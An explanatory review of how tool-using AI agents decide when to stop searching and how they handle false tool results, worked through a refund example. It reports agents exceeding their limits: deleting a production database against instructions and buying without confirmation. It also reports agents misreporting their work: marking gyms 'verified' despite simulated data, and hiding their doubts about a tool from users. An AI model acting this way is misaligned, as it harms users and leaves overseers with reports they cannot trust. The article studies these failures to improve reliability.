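# Reliability of AI agents that search and query data before they act

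## What do these agents do, and what would make one reliable?

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, calling a tool, seeing the result and deciding what to do next. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. A search engine or a database lets it look up facts that its training never covered, and a payment system or an email account lets it take actions whose effects last after the conversation ends. Many agents look up information and act on it in the same run. For example, a customer-service agent reads a billing record and then issues a refund, and a coding agent reads files and then edits or deletes them.

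Mistakes can do serious harm when an agent acts on what it has found. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's browsing agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model then outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, which names the tool and its arguments. The model cannot run the tool itself, so the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a message without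 a tool call, which ends the turn.

The surrounding program is the harness. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, put the relation as an equation: an agentic language model is a language model plus a harness. The harness builds the prompts, runs the tools and keeps track of the state of the run. It can also halt at certain calls until a person approves them, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out in a report for the Australian government. (They use a second word, scaffold, for the software that supplies tools and memory. Most writers let "harness" cover both.)

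At each step, the model sees only its context, which consists of the instructions, the user's messages and the results of earlier calls. Its only other information comes from training. The context has a maximum size, and Bolin notes that an agent could fill it by making hundreds of calls in one turn. Codex therefore replaces a long context with a shorter list of items that represents it. If the list omits something, the agent has to look it up again or continue without it. The agent's trajectory is the full sequence of calls, results and messages.

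This design goes back to a prompting method introduced in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). *ReAct* gave Google's model PaLM-540B a few worked examples in which a thought, an action and an observation followed one another, and let it continue in the same format on new tasks. At step $t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and picks an action $a_t$ according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, where the context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ is everything observed and done so far. *ReAct* added language to the set of possible actions. A thought changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation. It only adds text to the context, which the model can use to choose its next action.

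ReAct had three tools for answering questions of fact. One fetched the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, one found the next sentence containing a given phrase, and one submitted the answer. On Fever, a collection of claims to verify, ReAct scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for reasoning without tools. But on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, it scored 27.4% against 29.4%. The larger gain came in ALFWorld, a text game about finding and handling household objects, where the best version solved 71% of games, against 45% for the best version without thoughts. Yao and colleagues also read a sample of failed HotpotQA runs by hand. In 23% of them, a search returned nothing useful and the run never recovered. Another 47% failed through bad reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

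*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputed the reason for the gains. It traced them to how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, and found little benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions. Even replacing a word in the examples with a synonym could disrupt the results. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a way of writing prompts, though that use has faded. It matters less for current agents, which still alternate between thoughts and actions but, according to Reid and colleagues, owe much of their skill to training, including reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the outcome.

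In the original experiments, Yao and colleagues deliberately kept dangerous actions out of their agent's reach, a restriction that did not last. The agent could read Wikipedia but not edit it, and its purchases in a simulated web shop cost no real money.

### Looking things up and changing things

A read call is a tool call that only gathers information, such as a web search or a database lookup. A consequential action changes something outside the conversation, such as by moving money, sending a message or deleting a file. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Both kinds of call can go to the same system. For example, a database query that selects rows is a read call, while one that updates them is a consequential action. Databases and business interfaces are structured-data tools, meaning they return records with fixed fields, whereas a web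 search mostly returns unstructured text.

Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, ranks an agent's calls by how reversible they are, from harmless read-only queries to payments and software deployments. Xu recommends more verification, or a human's confirmation, as the risk rises.

Cognitive science has an older distinction that looks similar. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) studied people playing Tetris, a video game in which players turn and shift falling pieces to fill complete rows. They distinguished pragmatic actions, which bring the player physically closer to the goal, from epistemic actions, which uncover information that is hidden or hard to work out in the head. For example, a player may slide a piece to the left and then back again, which leaves the game as it was but can give the player information worth the lost time. They chose Tetris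 because it is so fast that one would expect players to waste no moves. They found that players rotated pieces more often than the final placement required.

They also held that players make more such moves as they become expert. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011) found the reverse in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*. The distinction holds either way, but the disagreement is a reason not to assume that extra looking is a sign of skill.

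*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents and describes three ways of preparing for a decision. An agent can acquire evidence it lacks, by searching or asking a question. It can transform evidence it already has into a more usable form, say by setting two records side by side. It can also probe, by taking an action to see what happens. In the paper's example from ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, an agent can wire a material into a circuit to find out whether it conducts electricity.

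The two distinctions do not match exactly. Kirsh and Maglio classify actions by their purpose, while the distinction between read calls and consequential actions depends on their effect. Wiring the circuit serves only to learn something, but it still changes the laboratory. Similarly, an agent that sends a small test payment to learn whether an account works has still spent the money. Liu and colleagues observe that the surface of an action does not reveal its purpose, so effect is the more practical test for anyone checking an agent from outside.

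### Where such agents work

AI agents act mostly in software. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside systems. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that modify something rose from 27% to 65% of use. These usage figures are estimated from downloads, which do not show whether an agent called the tool. Financial transactions were a small but fast-growing area of higher-stakes action.

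Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead examined nearly a million calls from customers of the company's programming interface. About half belonged to software engineering. Customer service, sales, finance, e-commerce and business intelligence each made up a few percent at most. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, although a Claude model made these classifications and could see only part of each customer's system. The 0.8% and Stein's 65% can both hold because editing a file counts as modifying something, but a programmer can usually undo it.

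By mid-2026, Reid and colleagues had found from conversations with industry that companies gave a fair amount of freedom to internal agents whose output staff could review, but limited customer-facing agents to narrow duties such as processing documents or answering queries from a handbook. Some suppliers have since gone beyond such narrow duties. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026), published on 1 December, describes new agents that process refunds in Amazon's software for customer-service departments.

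### A refund, step by step

A refund also makes a good test case because it is a small task that can go wrong in many ways. This example builds on one from Lin and colleagues. A customer's account has two charges of $49.99, which the billing system lists as C1 and C2. The customer complains that the second is a duplicate, and the agent's task is to refund the duplicate and notify the customer.

1. The agent must find the charge. It queries the billing database, which is a read call. It may open the wrong customer's account, or search the wrong dates and miss C2, or settle on C1.
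2. It must confirm that C2 duplicates C1. Two equal amounts on one day can be two real purchases, so it has to compare something more telling, such as the order behind each charge. The tempting error is to accept the matching amounts, or the customer's word, as proof.
3. It must check that C2 qualifies for a refund now. The company may set a time limit, or a human colleague may have refunded the charge an hour ago. The agent can skip this check, rely on an outdated policy page, or run the check on C1.
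4. It issues the refund, its first consequential action. The call needs the right tool, the right charge and the right amount. The agent can get any of these wrong, or make a correct call before it has finished steps 2 and 3. And if the payment system is slow to answer, the agent may assume failure, try again and pay the customer twice.
5. It notifies the customer. The refund tool returns an identifier, R42, and the message has to contain it. Here the agent may invent a number, copy one from a different refund, write before the refund has gone through, or stop after step 4 and never write at all.

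Steps 2 and 3 can come in either order, because Lin and colleagues require only that the agent has the necessary facts before it acts. They count a fact as established evidence only if the task itself or an earlier tool result has shown that it holds for the exact item the agent acts on. For example, reading $49.99 from C1 does not establish the amount of C2, even though the two amounts are identical.

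The right outcome may also be no refund. If C2 turns out to be a second, genuine order, the agent should stop, but only after confirming this. An agent that declines at step 1 because refunds are risky reaches the same final state without evidence that it is correct, and Lin and colleagues count this as a failure too.

Few of these errors produce an error message. A payment system will refund either C1 or C2, so a mix-up in step 1 can pass through step 4 and into a well-written message to the customer.

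### Capability and reliability

Reid and colleagues use "capability" to mean the ability to succeed under given conditions, and "reliability" to mean the ability to do so consistently over repeated trials. An agent that completes the refund correctly once has shown only capability. The difference matters more as volume grows. An agent that gets nine refunds in ten right looks impressive in a demonstration, but at a thousand refunds a day it gets about a hundred wrong.

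The average also doesn't show how an agent fails. Two agents can both be right 90% of the time, but one always fails on charges in foreign currencies while the other fails on a random tenth of all cases. A company can send the foreign charges to a human clerk and use the first agent for the rest with some confidence. It can't do this with the second agent because it doesn't know which cases will fail.

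Rabanser and colleagues draw on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people to divide reliability into four parts: whether the agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with small changes such as a new date format or a rephrased request, whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do. They treat all four as separate from capability, so a less capable agent can be more reliable, within its limits, than a highly capable one. They applied their metrics to 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

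Repeated success is not quite enough to make an agent reliable. Suppose the agent reads the record of C1, never opens C2, and refunds C2 anyway. C2 happens to be a duplicate and to qualify, so the customer receives the right amount and a message with the right number, and comparing the final state of the database with the correct one reveals no error. Lin and colleagues would still call the refund unsupported, because the agent never opened C2.

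The customer got the money, which was the correct outcome, but the agent did nothing to find out whether C2 was a real purchase. If it had been, the agent would have made the same calls and paid out the same sum. Running the same task a hundred times would not expose the problem, since the agent could succeed every time. To catch it, a tester has to change the facts behind C2 or read the trajectory.

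The trajectory shows which information the agent had when it acted, but Lin and colleagues note that it does not show what the model relied on. An agent might open the record of C2, ignore it and refund the charge anyway. So a complete set of checks does not prove that an agent is reliable, though a missing check is good reason to doubt it. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the trouble often began before any action, with agents that either stopped investigating too early or acted before they had finished.

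## How does an agent decide that it has searched enough?

After every tool result, an agent either makes another read call or stops looking. In a basic agent, the model alone makes this choice. An agent over-searches if it makes lookups that aren't worth the resources they use, and under-searches if it stops while another lookup would still be worth it. Theories of search mostly measure a lookup's value by how much information it brings in. But when an agent is about to issue a refund, that value depends at least as much on what a mistake would cost.

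### When to leave a source

Biologists studied the problem in animals. An animal feeding on a bush finds berries more slowly as it strips the bush, and at some point it does better to walk to another one. In 1976 Eric Charnov worked out when, in what biologists call the marginal value theorem. The animal should leave when its rate of gain in the present patch falls to the average rate for the whole habitat. If $g(t)$ is the food it has gained after time $t$ in a patch and $\tau$ is the travel time between patches, its overall rate is $g(t)/(t+\tau)$. This is highest at the time $t^*$ for which

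$$g'(t^*) = \frac{g(t^*)}{t^*+\tau}.$$

The theorem predicts that animals stay longer in a patch when patches are farther apart, and experimenters found this in great tits. Guinea pigs and armadillos roughly followed the theorem but stayed longer than it predicts.

*Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) applied the same reasoning to people looking for information. Its patch models cover how long to stay with one cluster of information, such as a website. Its scent models cover how people judge a source's value from nearby cues, and its diet models cover which items are worth pursuing.

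The patch model is easy to apply to an agent. Suppose an agent reads a company's help site, where the first page yields five useful facts, the second three, the third two and the rest none. Reading each page takes one call. If finding another site like this also takes one call, the agent averages 2.5 facts per call by leaving after one page, 2.67 after two and 2.5 after three, so it should leave after two. If finding another site took four calls, it should read the third page as well.

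The theorem measures information per unit of time, regardless of whether that information helps decide the case. Ten pages of refund policy can quickly yield many facts, none of them about charge C2, while the order record behind C2 may take three slow calls to yield the one fact that decides the case. The theorem also doesn't account for what the agent does after the search, so the search it prescribes is the same whether the agent is going to write a summary or move money.

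### What one more lookup is worth

Decision theory supplies the missing term. The value of information is the best result an agent can expect with a lookup, minus the best it can expect without one. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that C2 is a duplicate. A right refund is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0 and a wrong refund is worth −20. Refunding immediately yields, on average,

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-20) = -1.1.$$

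Doing nothing is better, so the best result without a lookup is 0. Suppose the agent can open the order records, and that they show for certain whether the charge is a duplicate. Nine times in ten the agent finds a duplicate and refunds it, and otherwise it leaves the charge alone. The average result is then 0.9, so the lookup is worth 0.9.

If the penalty for a wrong refund is only 1, refunding immediately yields 0.8. The same lookup still raises the result to 0.9, but the gain is now just 0.1. The agent is equally sure in both cases, so it can't decide whether to keep looking from its confidence alone.

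In general, if the agent's confidence is $p$ and a wrong refund costs $L$, a conclusive lookup is worth the smaller of $p$ and $(1-p)L$. Without the lookup, refunding is better than doing nothing only if $p > L/(1+L)$, a threshold of 50% for $L=1$ and about 95.2% for $L=20$.

| Confidence that C2 is a duplicate | Value of the lookup if a wrong refund costs 1 | Value if it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
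| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.02 |

If each lookup costs 0.05, the agent should stop searching once it is 95% confident when a wrong refund costs 1, but should continue until it is 99.75% confident when a wrong refund costs 20.

Most lookups are less conclusive than this one. Suppose the agent can check whether both charges came from the same payment terminal, which is the case for 90% of duplicates and 50% of genuine pairs. A match raises its confidence that the charge is a duplicate from 90% to 94%, still below the 95.2% needed to justify a refund. The agent should therefore do nothing whatever the check shows, so the check on its own is worth nothing. But if the agent can make two independent checks of this strength and both match, its confidence reaches 96.7% and a refund becomes worthwhile. Together the two checks are worth about 0.23,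 but an agent that considered only its next call would make neither.

The calculation also requires the agent's confidence to be roughly accurate. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which language models predicted their own chances of success poorly. If an agent is 99% sure but right only 90% of the time, it will value the lookup at 0.2 when it is really worth 0.9, and it will refund without looking if the lookup costs more than 0.2.

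### Agents that keep searching

DeepResearchGym is an open search service that outside developers connect their agents to. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests to it from the second half of 2025, grouped into 3.97 million sessions. Nearly half the sessions contained a single query, and about 90% of the rest contained ten or fewer.

A language model labeled how each query differed from the one before. In fact-seeking sessions, the most common kind by far, a third of the steps repeated the previous query almost exactly, and this share rose to 43% by the ninth step. Across all sessions, the repeated queries returned mostly the same documents, with an average overlap of 78%. In Charnov's terms, the agent keeps foraging in a patch it has already depleted. Agents broadened a query in only 9% of steps. They also tended to request a fixed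 number of documents, and changed that number in only 1.35% of sessions.

The logs don't record how the agents interpreted the results, so an agent that fails to notice a dead end looks the same in them as one that notices it and carries on.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, studied an agent's judgement of its search results separately from its decision to keep searching. They gave agents questions from HotpotQA, a search tool covering ten paragraphs and a limit of eight actions. In some runs, they silently broke the tool so that every search returned a paragraph belonging to a different question. In others, the tool recovered after one, two or three failures, so giving up immediately was also a mistake. They asked the model for a one-word verdict on each result, useful or useless, in a copy of the conversation, which kept the verdicts out of the original.

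The models called the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B answered only 1 of 292 questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1 of 284. When the experimenters forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

The expectation that another search would work does not explain well why the models kept searching. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to estimate their chances, Llama-3.1-8B rated its chances higher for answering right away than for searching again at 595 decision points, but it answered at only 32 of them.

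A success rate cannot show why an agent stopped, because an agent that always waits for its last action may score just as well. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions made at the same step:

$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all results useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful}).$$

$\Delta$ is positive if an agent stops because useless results have accumulated, and zero if it decides based on the step number. Without help, all four open models scored slightly below zero, between −0.11 and −0.02.

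Adding information to the prompt changed when the models stopped, but mostly not how they decided to stop. When the prompt stated the eight-action limit, the smaller models gave most of their answers to broken-tool questions on the last action. When it stated a limit of sixteen, they waited until the sixteenth action and made about twice as many calls, without succeeding more often. Showing them a running count of useless results didn't make them use that count to decide when to stop.

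Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode produced the opposite failure, stopping too early. The model answered from memory on 97% of the broken-tool questions, up from 11% without reasoning. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, without being prompted to, based its decision to stop partly on the evidence, and even it often searched until it ran out of actions.

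### Searching for what the model already believes

The value of a search also depends on where the queries come from. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) tested models without tools on BrowseComp, a benchmark of obscure questions meant to require long browsing. MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of them right in at least one of four attempts. Fan and colleagues then gave the models a search tool over a fixed library, with every document supporting the right answer removed. MiniMax's score fell to 8.0%, and the average for six models fell from 26.1% to 6.2%.

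Researchers traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared. For every model, this information came from the model's own reasoning rather than a search result in more than half the queries, and the share grew as the search went on. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

Ning and colleagues report that 54% of the new words in agents' queries had appeared in earlier results. This is compatible with the previous finding, though it sounds like the opposite, because a word can appear both in a document and in the model's own guess. A match doesn't show which one the agent took it from.

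Starting from a hunch is often sensible because a good guess can save a lot of browsing, but it becomes a problem when the agent looks only for supporting evidence. An agent that believes charge C2 is a duplicate may compare the amounts, dates and merchant names. Matches there are weak evidence, since two genuine purchases would probably match too. Checking the order records would be more useful because they could prove the agent wrong.

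Fan and colleagues treat the fall in scores as a failure, arguing that a robust agent would have kept its plausible answer when the search found nothing. That standard is reasonable for a quiz, but an agent that is about to act may be right to lose confidence in a belief that no document supports. An agent that declines to answer also gets the same score as one that answers wrongly.

One study tested how agents search when they can't rely on memory, using 335 new questions that each depended on a fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, eleven models scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51–77% on BrowseComp. People solved about 30% of each set, so the new questions were probably no harder in themselves. Searches were also longer on the new questions, and most of the quick answers common on BrowseComp disappeared. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026),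 another benchmark built on recent facts, similarly found that even leading models scored under 50% with web tools and under 11% without.

### Agents that look in too few places

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, designed a problem in which the model's background knowledge was of no use. Their agents moved around a grid map and could discover what was in each cell only by visiting it. The map contained tasks with meaningless labels, and an agent could complete some of these tasks only after finishing others.

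Park and colleagues counted a move as an error if no reasonable strategy would make it, such as circling through cells the agent had already seen. They classified an error as a failure to explore if no known task was ready to complete, and as a failure to exploit, meaning to use what the agent had found, if the final task was ready but the agent went elsewhere. When both exploring and completing a task made sense, they counted an error as both kinds of failure.

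Across 13 models, exploration errors explained nearly all the variation in success ($R^2 = 0.947$, on a logarithmic scale of errors), while exploitation errors explained almost none ($R^2 = 0.006$). The design partly explains this, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent can't finish a task it hasn't found. A bad move also wasted only one step. The result is good evidence that agents often search too few places, but it doesn't show how much searching is enough before an agent makes a payment.

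Adding a sentence to the prompt that told GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration raised its success rate from 63% to 80%, while a sentence that favoured exploitation lowered it to 50%. In a separate comparison, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63% to 93% when the harness kept a list of explored cells and known tasks and showed it to the model. Its successful runs also took fewer steps.

An agent can search too much and too little in the same run. *Failing to Explore* (2026) asked models to find the highest point of a hidden landscape with a limited number of queries. The models often settled on a local peak early and spent most of their remaining queries on nearby points. They did worse than simple scripted strategies. Such an agent uses its whole budget, so its search would look thorough to someone who only counted its queries.

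In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a budget of simulated laboratory tests with noisy readings. Three models spent most of the budget re-testing candidates, and a fourth relied on single readings on one set of problems. A list of untried candidates reduced the re-testing. As in the grid, some of the trouble seems to come from poor record-keeping, and a harness can keep the records instead.

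### Teaching an agent to stop, or forcing it to

Developers can train a model to judge better when to stop searching. *CaRT* does this with pairs of nearly identical examples. Liu, Qu and colleagues took simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient and looked for the point where one more answer sharply raised the chance of a correct diagnosis. They labelled the conversation up to that point "terminate". Then they replaced the last question and answer with less useful ones, so that the chance of a correct diagnosis fell below 30%, and labelled the result "continue". Each example came with a written explanation of its label. The two versions are about equally long, so a model can't tell them apart by length.

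Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more likely to stop as conversations grew longer, regardless of their content. The CaRT model stopped at better moments and reached more correct diagnoses than a simple policy that asked the same number of questions on average. Its advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which were unlike its training cases. On those conditions, the untrained and ordinarily fine-tuned models did worse than the simple policy.

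The method needs training cases in which someone can measure the chance of success at each step, and a target chance of success that reflects how much harm a mistake would do. One variant of CaRT rewarded stopping once the chance of a right diagnosis reached 50%. For a refund, 50% is the break-even point if a mistake does as much harm as a correct decision does good. If a mistake does 20 times as much harm, the agent has to be more than 95% sure.

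A rule that stops the search when its usefulness falls below a threshold is closer to the marginal value theorem. In *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, Xiong and colleagues (2026) scored each search during training by how new its results were and how much they helped with the question. If the score stayed low for several searches in a row, a controller sent the model a message to stop. If recent searches had been useful but the model's confidence in the correct answer was still low, the controller sent a message to search once more. The researchers gradually removed these messages, so the finished model searches without them.

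Averaged over seven benchmarks, their 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 9.4 percentage points higher than that of one version of Search-R1, which learned to search only from whether its final answers were correct. The gain over the better version of Search-R1 was just under five points. Part of the gain came from a separate mechanism that controlled how much of each document the model saw. In tests on a smaller model, removing the stop and continue messages lowered accuracy by about three points.

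Qian and Liu (2025), in *Scent of Knowledge*, built foraging theory directly into the reward:

$$R = \beta^{\max(0,\,T-2)}\,(R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha R_{\text{gain}}).$$

Here $R_{\text{outcome}}$ measures whether the answer is right, and $R_{\text{gain}}$ measures how much of the needed evidence the model found. Since $\beta$ is below 1, every step $T$ beyond the second reduces the total. Their model outperformed the methods they compared it with. But a wrong answer and no answer both score zero for the outcome, so this reward gives the model no reason to decline to answer when it is unsure. The training by Xiong and colleagues doesn't penalize wrong answers either. Both methods teach a model to find answers efficiently, but an agent that issues refunds would still have to learn separately that a wrong refund is worse than none.

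The harness can instead decide when to stop the search. In the experiment with the broken search tool, Zhang and colleagues had the harness remove every option except answering once the model had judged five results in a row useless. This raised success rates by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over broken, working and recovering tools. The method needs no training and can add very little computation, because software can often extract the model's judgment of each result from its written reasoning. Judging results by how many words they shared with the question instead worked about as well.

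How well a fixed rule works depends on the number chosen. Zhang and colleagues chose five using tools that recovered within three failures. When a tool took longer, the rule could end the search just before the tool recovered. The rule also makes the model answer from what it has, usually its memory. This can work for trivia, but a model couldn't have learned in training whether C2 is a duplicate. After five useless results, a refund agent should stop searching and send the case to a person without releasing the refund.

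A limit on useless results also does not stop an agent from paying as soon as it finds one matching amount. To prevent that, a rule has to specify which facts the agent must establish before it pays.

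## What happens when a search or tool returns something false?

A rule can list the facts an agent must establish before it pays, but the rule works only if the results the agent relies on are true. If the billing system wrongly links charges C1 and C2 to the same order, an agent can make every required check and still refund a genuine purchase.

### Four sources of false results

Some false results are plain errors. A database may have imported one order twice, or a search tool may have summarized a page incorrectly. Other results are out of date, such as a help page that still gives last year's time limit for refunds. A shop or seller may also slant information to steer buyers toward whatever earns it the most. Finally, someone may plant a falsehood. For example, a customer may falsely write in an order note that the billing team has already confirmed that the order is a duplicate.

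The right check depends on why the result is false or misleading. A second source can expose an error, unless it copied the first. A date can show that a page is outdated. Checking a slanted page sentence by sentence may turn up nothing, because every sentence can be true. Someone who plants a falsehood can also forge the date and the second source.

A true result can mislead too. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes search agents that find accurate evidence about a neighbouring question and transfer its answer to the question they were asked. An agent that reads the correct record of C1 and applies it to C2 makes the same mistake. (Agents also get wrong answers from correct databases by querying or reading them badly, which is a separate problem.)

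### An experiment with corrupted tools

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models three tools and altered what the tools returned.

The first tool was a web search. The agents had 418 factual questions to answer and chose their own queries. Another language model then rewrote the real search results to support a false answer and remove the right one. In one version, the false answer was plausible, such as Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, for a question about the current German chancellor. A second version used the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11", and a third used an invented name, such as Teslan Fengrave.

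The second tool was a sub-agent, another language model that handles part of the agent's task. It returned five-sentence summaries of papers and novels. In the plausible version, one main claim was false. For example, in the summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, the false claim was that the design uses convolution instead of attention.

The third tool ran code for 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed factor and reversed the sign in half the problems. The factor was between 1.01 and 2 in the plausible version.

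Yang and colleagues measured two rates:

$$\text{adoption} = P(\text{final answer uses the false content} \mid \text{a tool returned it})$$

$$\text{override} = P(\text{final answer uses it} \mid \text{a tool returned it, and the model is right without the tool}).$$

A model counted as right without the tool if it answered correctly in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages over the 14 models for the plausible falsehoods.

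| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Agents adopted less plausible falsehoods less often, but they still adopted many of them. In web search, they adopted an average of 12.6% of unrelated answers and 36.9% of invented ones. An invented name at least fits a question that asks for a person, unlike an unrelated answer such as "11". In the arithmetic problems, agents adopted 56% of the plausible false results that kept the right sign, but only 15% of those with the wrong sign. They seem to catch obvious falsehoods much more often than those that take a calculation to detect.

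Stronger models had the same problem. On a subset of 90 search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the plausible falsehood about half the time, with override rates of 33–40%.

Errors also accumulate when an agent needs several tools. In another test, six models had to find a literary fact, look up the corresponding number in a table, and use it in a calculation. With correct tools, they got over 98% of the tasks right. When both the fact and the calculation came back corrupted, accuracy fell to 26% with a sub-agent and 20% with web search.

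### Should an agent trust its tools?

Developers give agents tools because the models' own knowledge is incomplete and out of date, so one could object that an agent that adopts what its tools return is doing what they want. The adoption rate doesn't refute this objection, because it also counts questions on which the model had no better information.

The override rate covers only cases in which the model would probably have been right without the tool, so the tool made the answer worse. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they answered without searching, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the corrupted results.

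This is a good answer for arithmetic and for facts that never change, but a weaker one for facts that do. When memory and a search result conflict, an agent can't tell from the conflict alone which is out of date, and trusting the search is usually the better policy. But the override rate in web search was about the same for facts that never change (54%) as for those that change fast (56%), so outdated memory can't be the main reason for the overrides.

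The override rate can also count lucky guesses. On one set of four-choice questions about long documents, the rate reached 91.9%. Without the documents, the models answered only 40% correctly, and a model guessing at random would get at least two of three attempts right on about 16% of such questions. Some of the overridden answers were probably guesses that the agent was right to abandon.

The search test was also severe, because the false answer kept coming back whatever the agent searched for. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) distinguishes this from cases where an early result misleads the agent but later calls return good evidence. It identifies the main risk as feedback that stays misleading and prevents the agent from recovering.

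The refund agent doesn't already know what a record should contain, so it can detect a false one only by comparing it with another source, such as the order behind each charge or the payment processor's log.

### Doubting a result and passing it on

Agents often seem to notice that something is wrong. Nearly all the models ran more code when the output was corrupted than when it was correct. Yang and colleagues also read the reasoning behind the final answers, where the models' providers made it available. In the arithmetic runs that ended with a false answer, Qwen3-235B had mentioned a conflict 96% of the time and the correct value 64% of the time. It gave the false answer anyway. (Some of these conflicts concerned rounding or formatting, so not every mention was a real doubt about the number.)

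Agents rarely tell the user about their doubts about a tool. Across web search and code, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained a falsehood included a warning that the tool might be unreliable. Most of these warnings came from one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, and without it the share was 1.5%.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar gap in longer runs that had failed. In 68 of these runs (72%), the agents had received evidence against their mistaken belief or action before the failure showed. They acted on that evidence in only 7 runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. In one case, an agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

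As with Zhang and colleagues' broken search tool, the models' assessments were often better than their next actions. A harness could prompt for the assessment separately and withhold the answer when the assessment is unfavorable.

### What reduces overreliance

The simplest remedy that Yang and colleagues tried was an extra instruction in the prompt. In one version, they told the model to compare each result with what it already knew and with the constraints of the task. In another, they told it to verify conflicting results with more tool calls, and in a third, to report conflicts to the user. The table shows averages for six models. Adoption is the share of plausible falsehoods that agents adopted, and accuracy is their score when the tool was correct.

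| Instruction | Search: adoption | Search: accuracy | Sub-agent: adoption | Sub-agent: accuracy | Code: adoption | Code: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 39.0% | 68.1% | 40.2% | 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 90.9% | 29.3% | 63.7% | 31.2% | 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 94.2% | 35.2% | 69.9% | 30.4% | 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.0% | 66.4% | 38.6% | 99.9% |

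The instruction to compare reduced adoption of false results most for two of the three tools, but it also made some models less likely to accept correct ones. Qwen3-30B's accuracy with a correct search tool fell from 91% to 72%. Yang and colleagues prefer the instruction to verify, which barely reduced accuracy. Their experiment may understate the value of verifying, because the agents could check a search result only with the same corrupted search tool. An agent with a second, independent system would have a better chance of catching the error.

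Labeling search results by reliability helped a little. When each result was labeled "low" reliability and agents were prompted to consider the label, they adopted 70.3% of the falsehoods, down from 75.4%.

Further training of three models did not help much either. The methods were fine-tuning on successful runs, preference training that favored answers resisting a false result, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Preference training made all three models less likely to adopt a falsehood, but by less than five percentage points. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on successful runs in which the tools returned correct results made it about 12 points more likely to adopt one.

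A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of three models as they used the code tool could distinguish correct from corrupted output almost perfectly. Pushing that activity in the direction associated with corrupted output generally made the models adopt the tool's output less often, but accuracy improved clearly in only one model. Strong pushes made all three worse, even when the tool was correct.

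In arithmetic, agents adopted 40% of the wrong numbers that came from the code tool, but only 2% when the user stated the same numbers in the prompt. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, including whether the model had a tool at all. Even so, a model's tendency to reject wrong numbers in a chat is a poor guide to how it will treat those from a tool.

### Outdated and misleading surroundings

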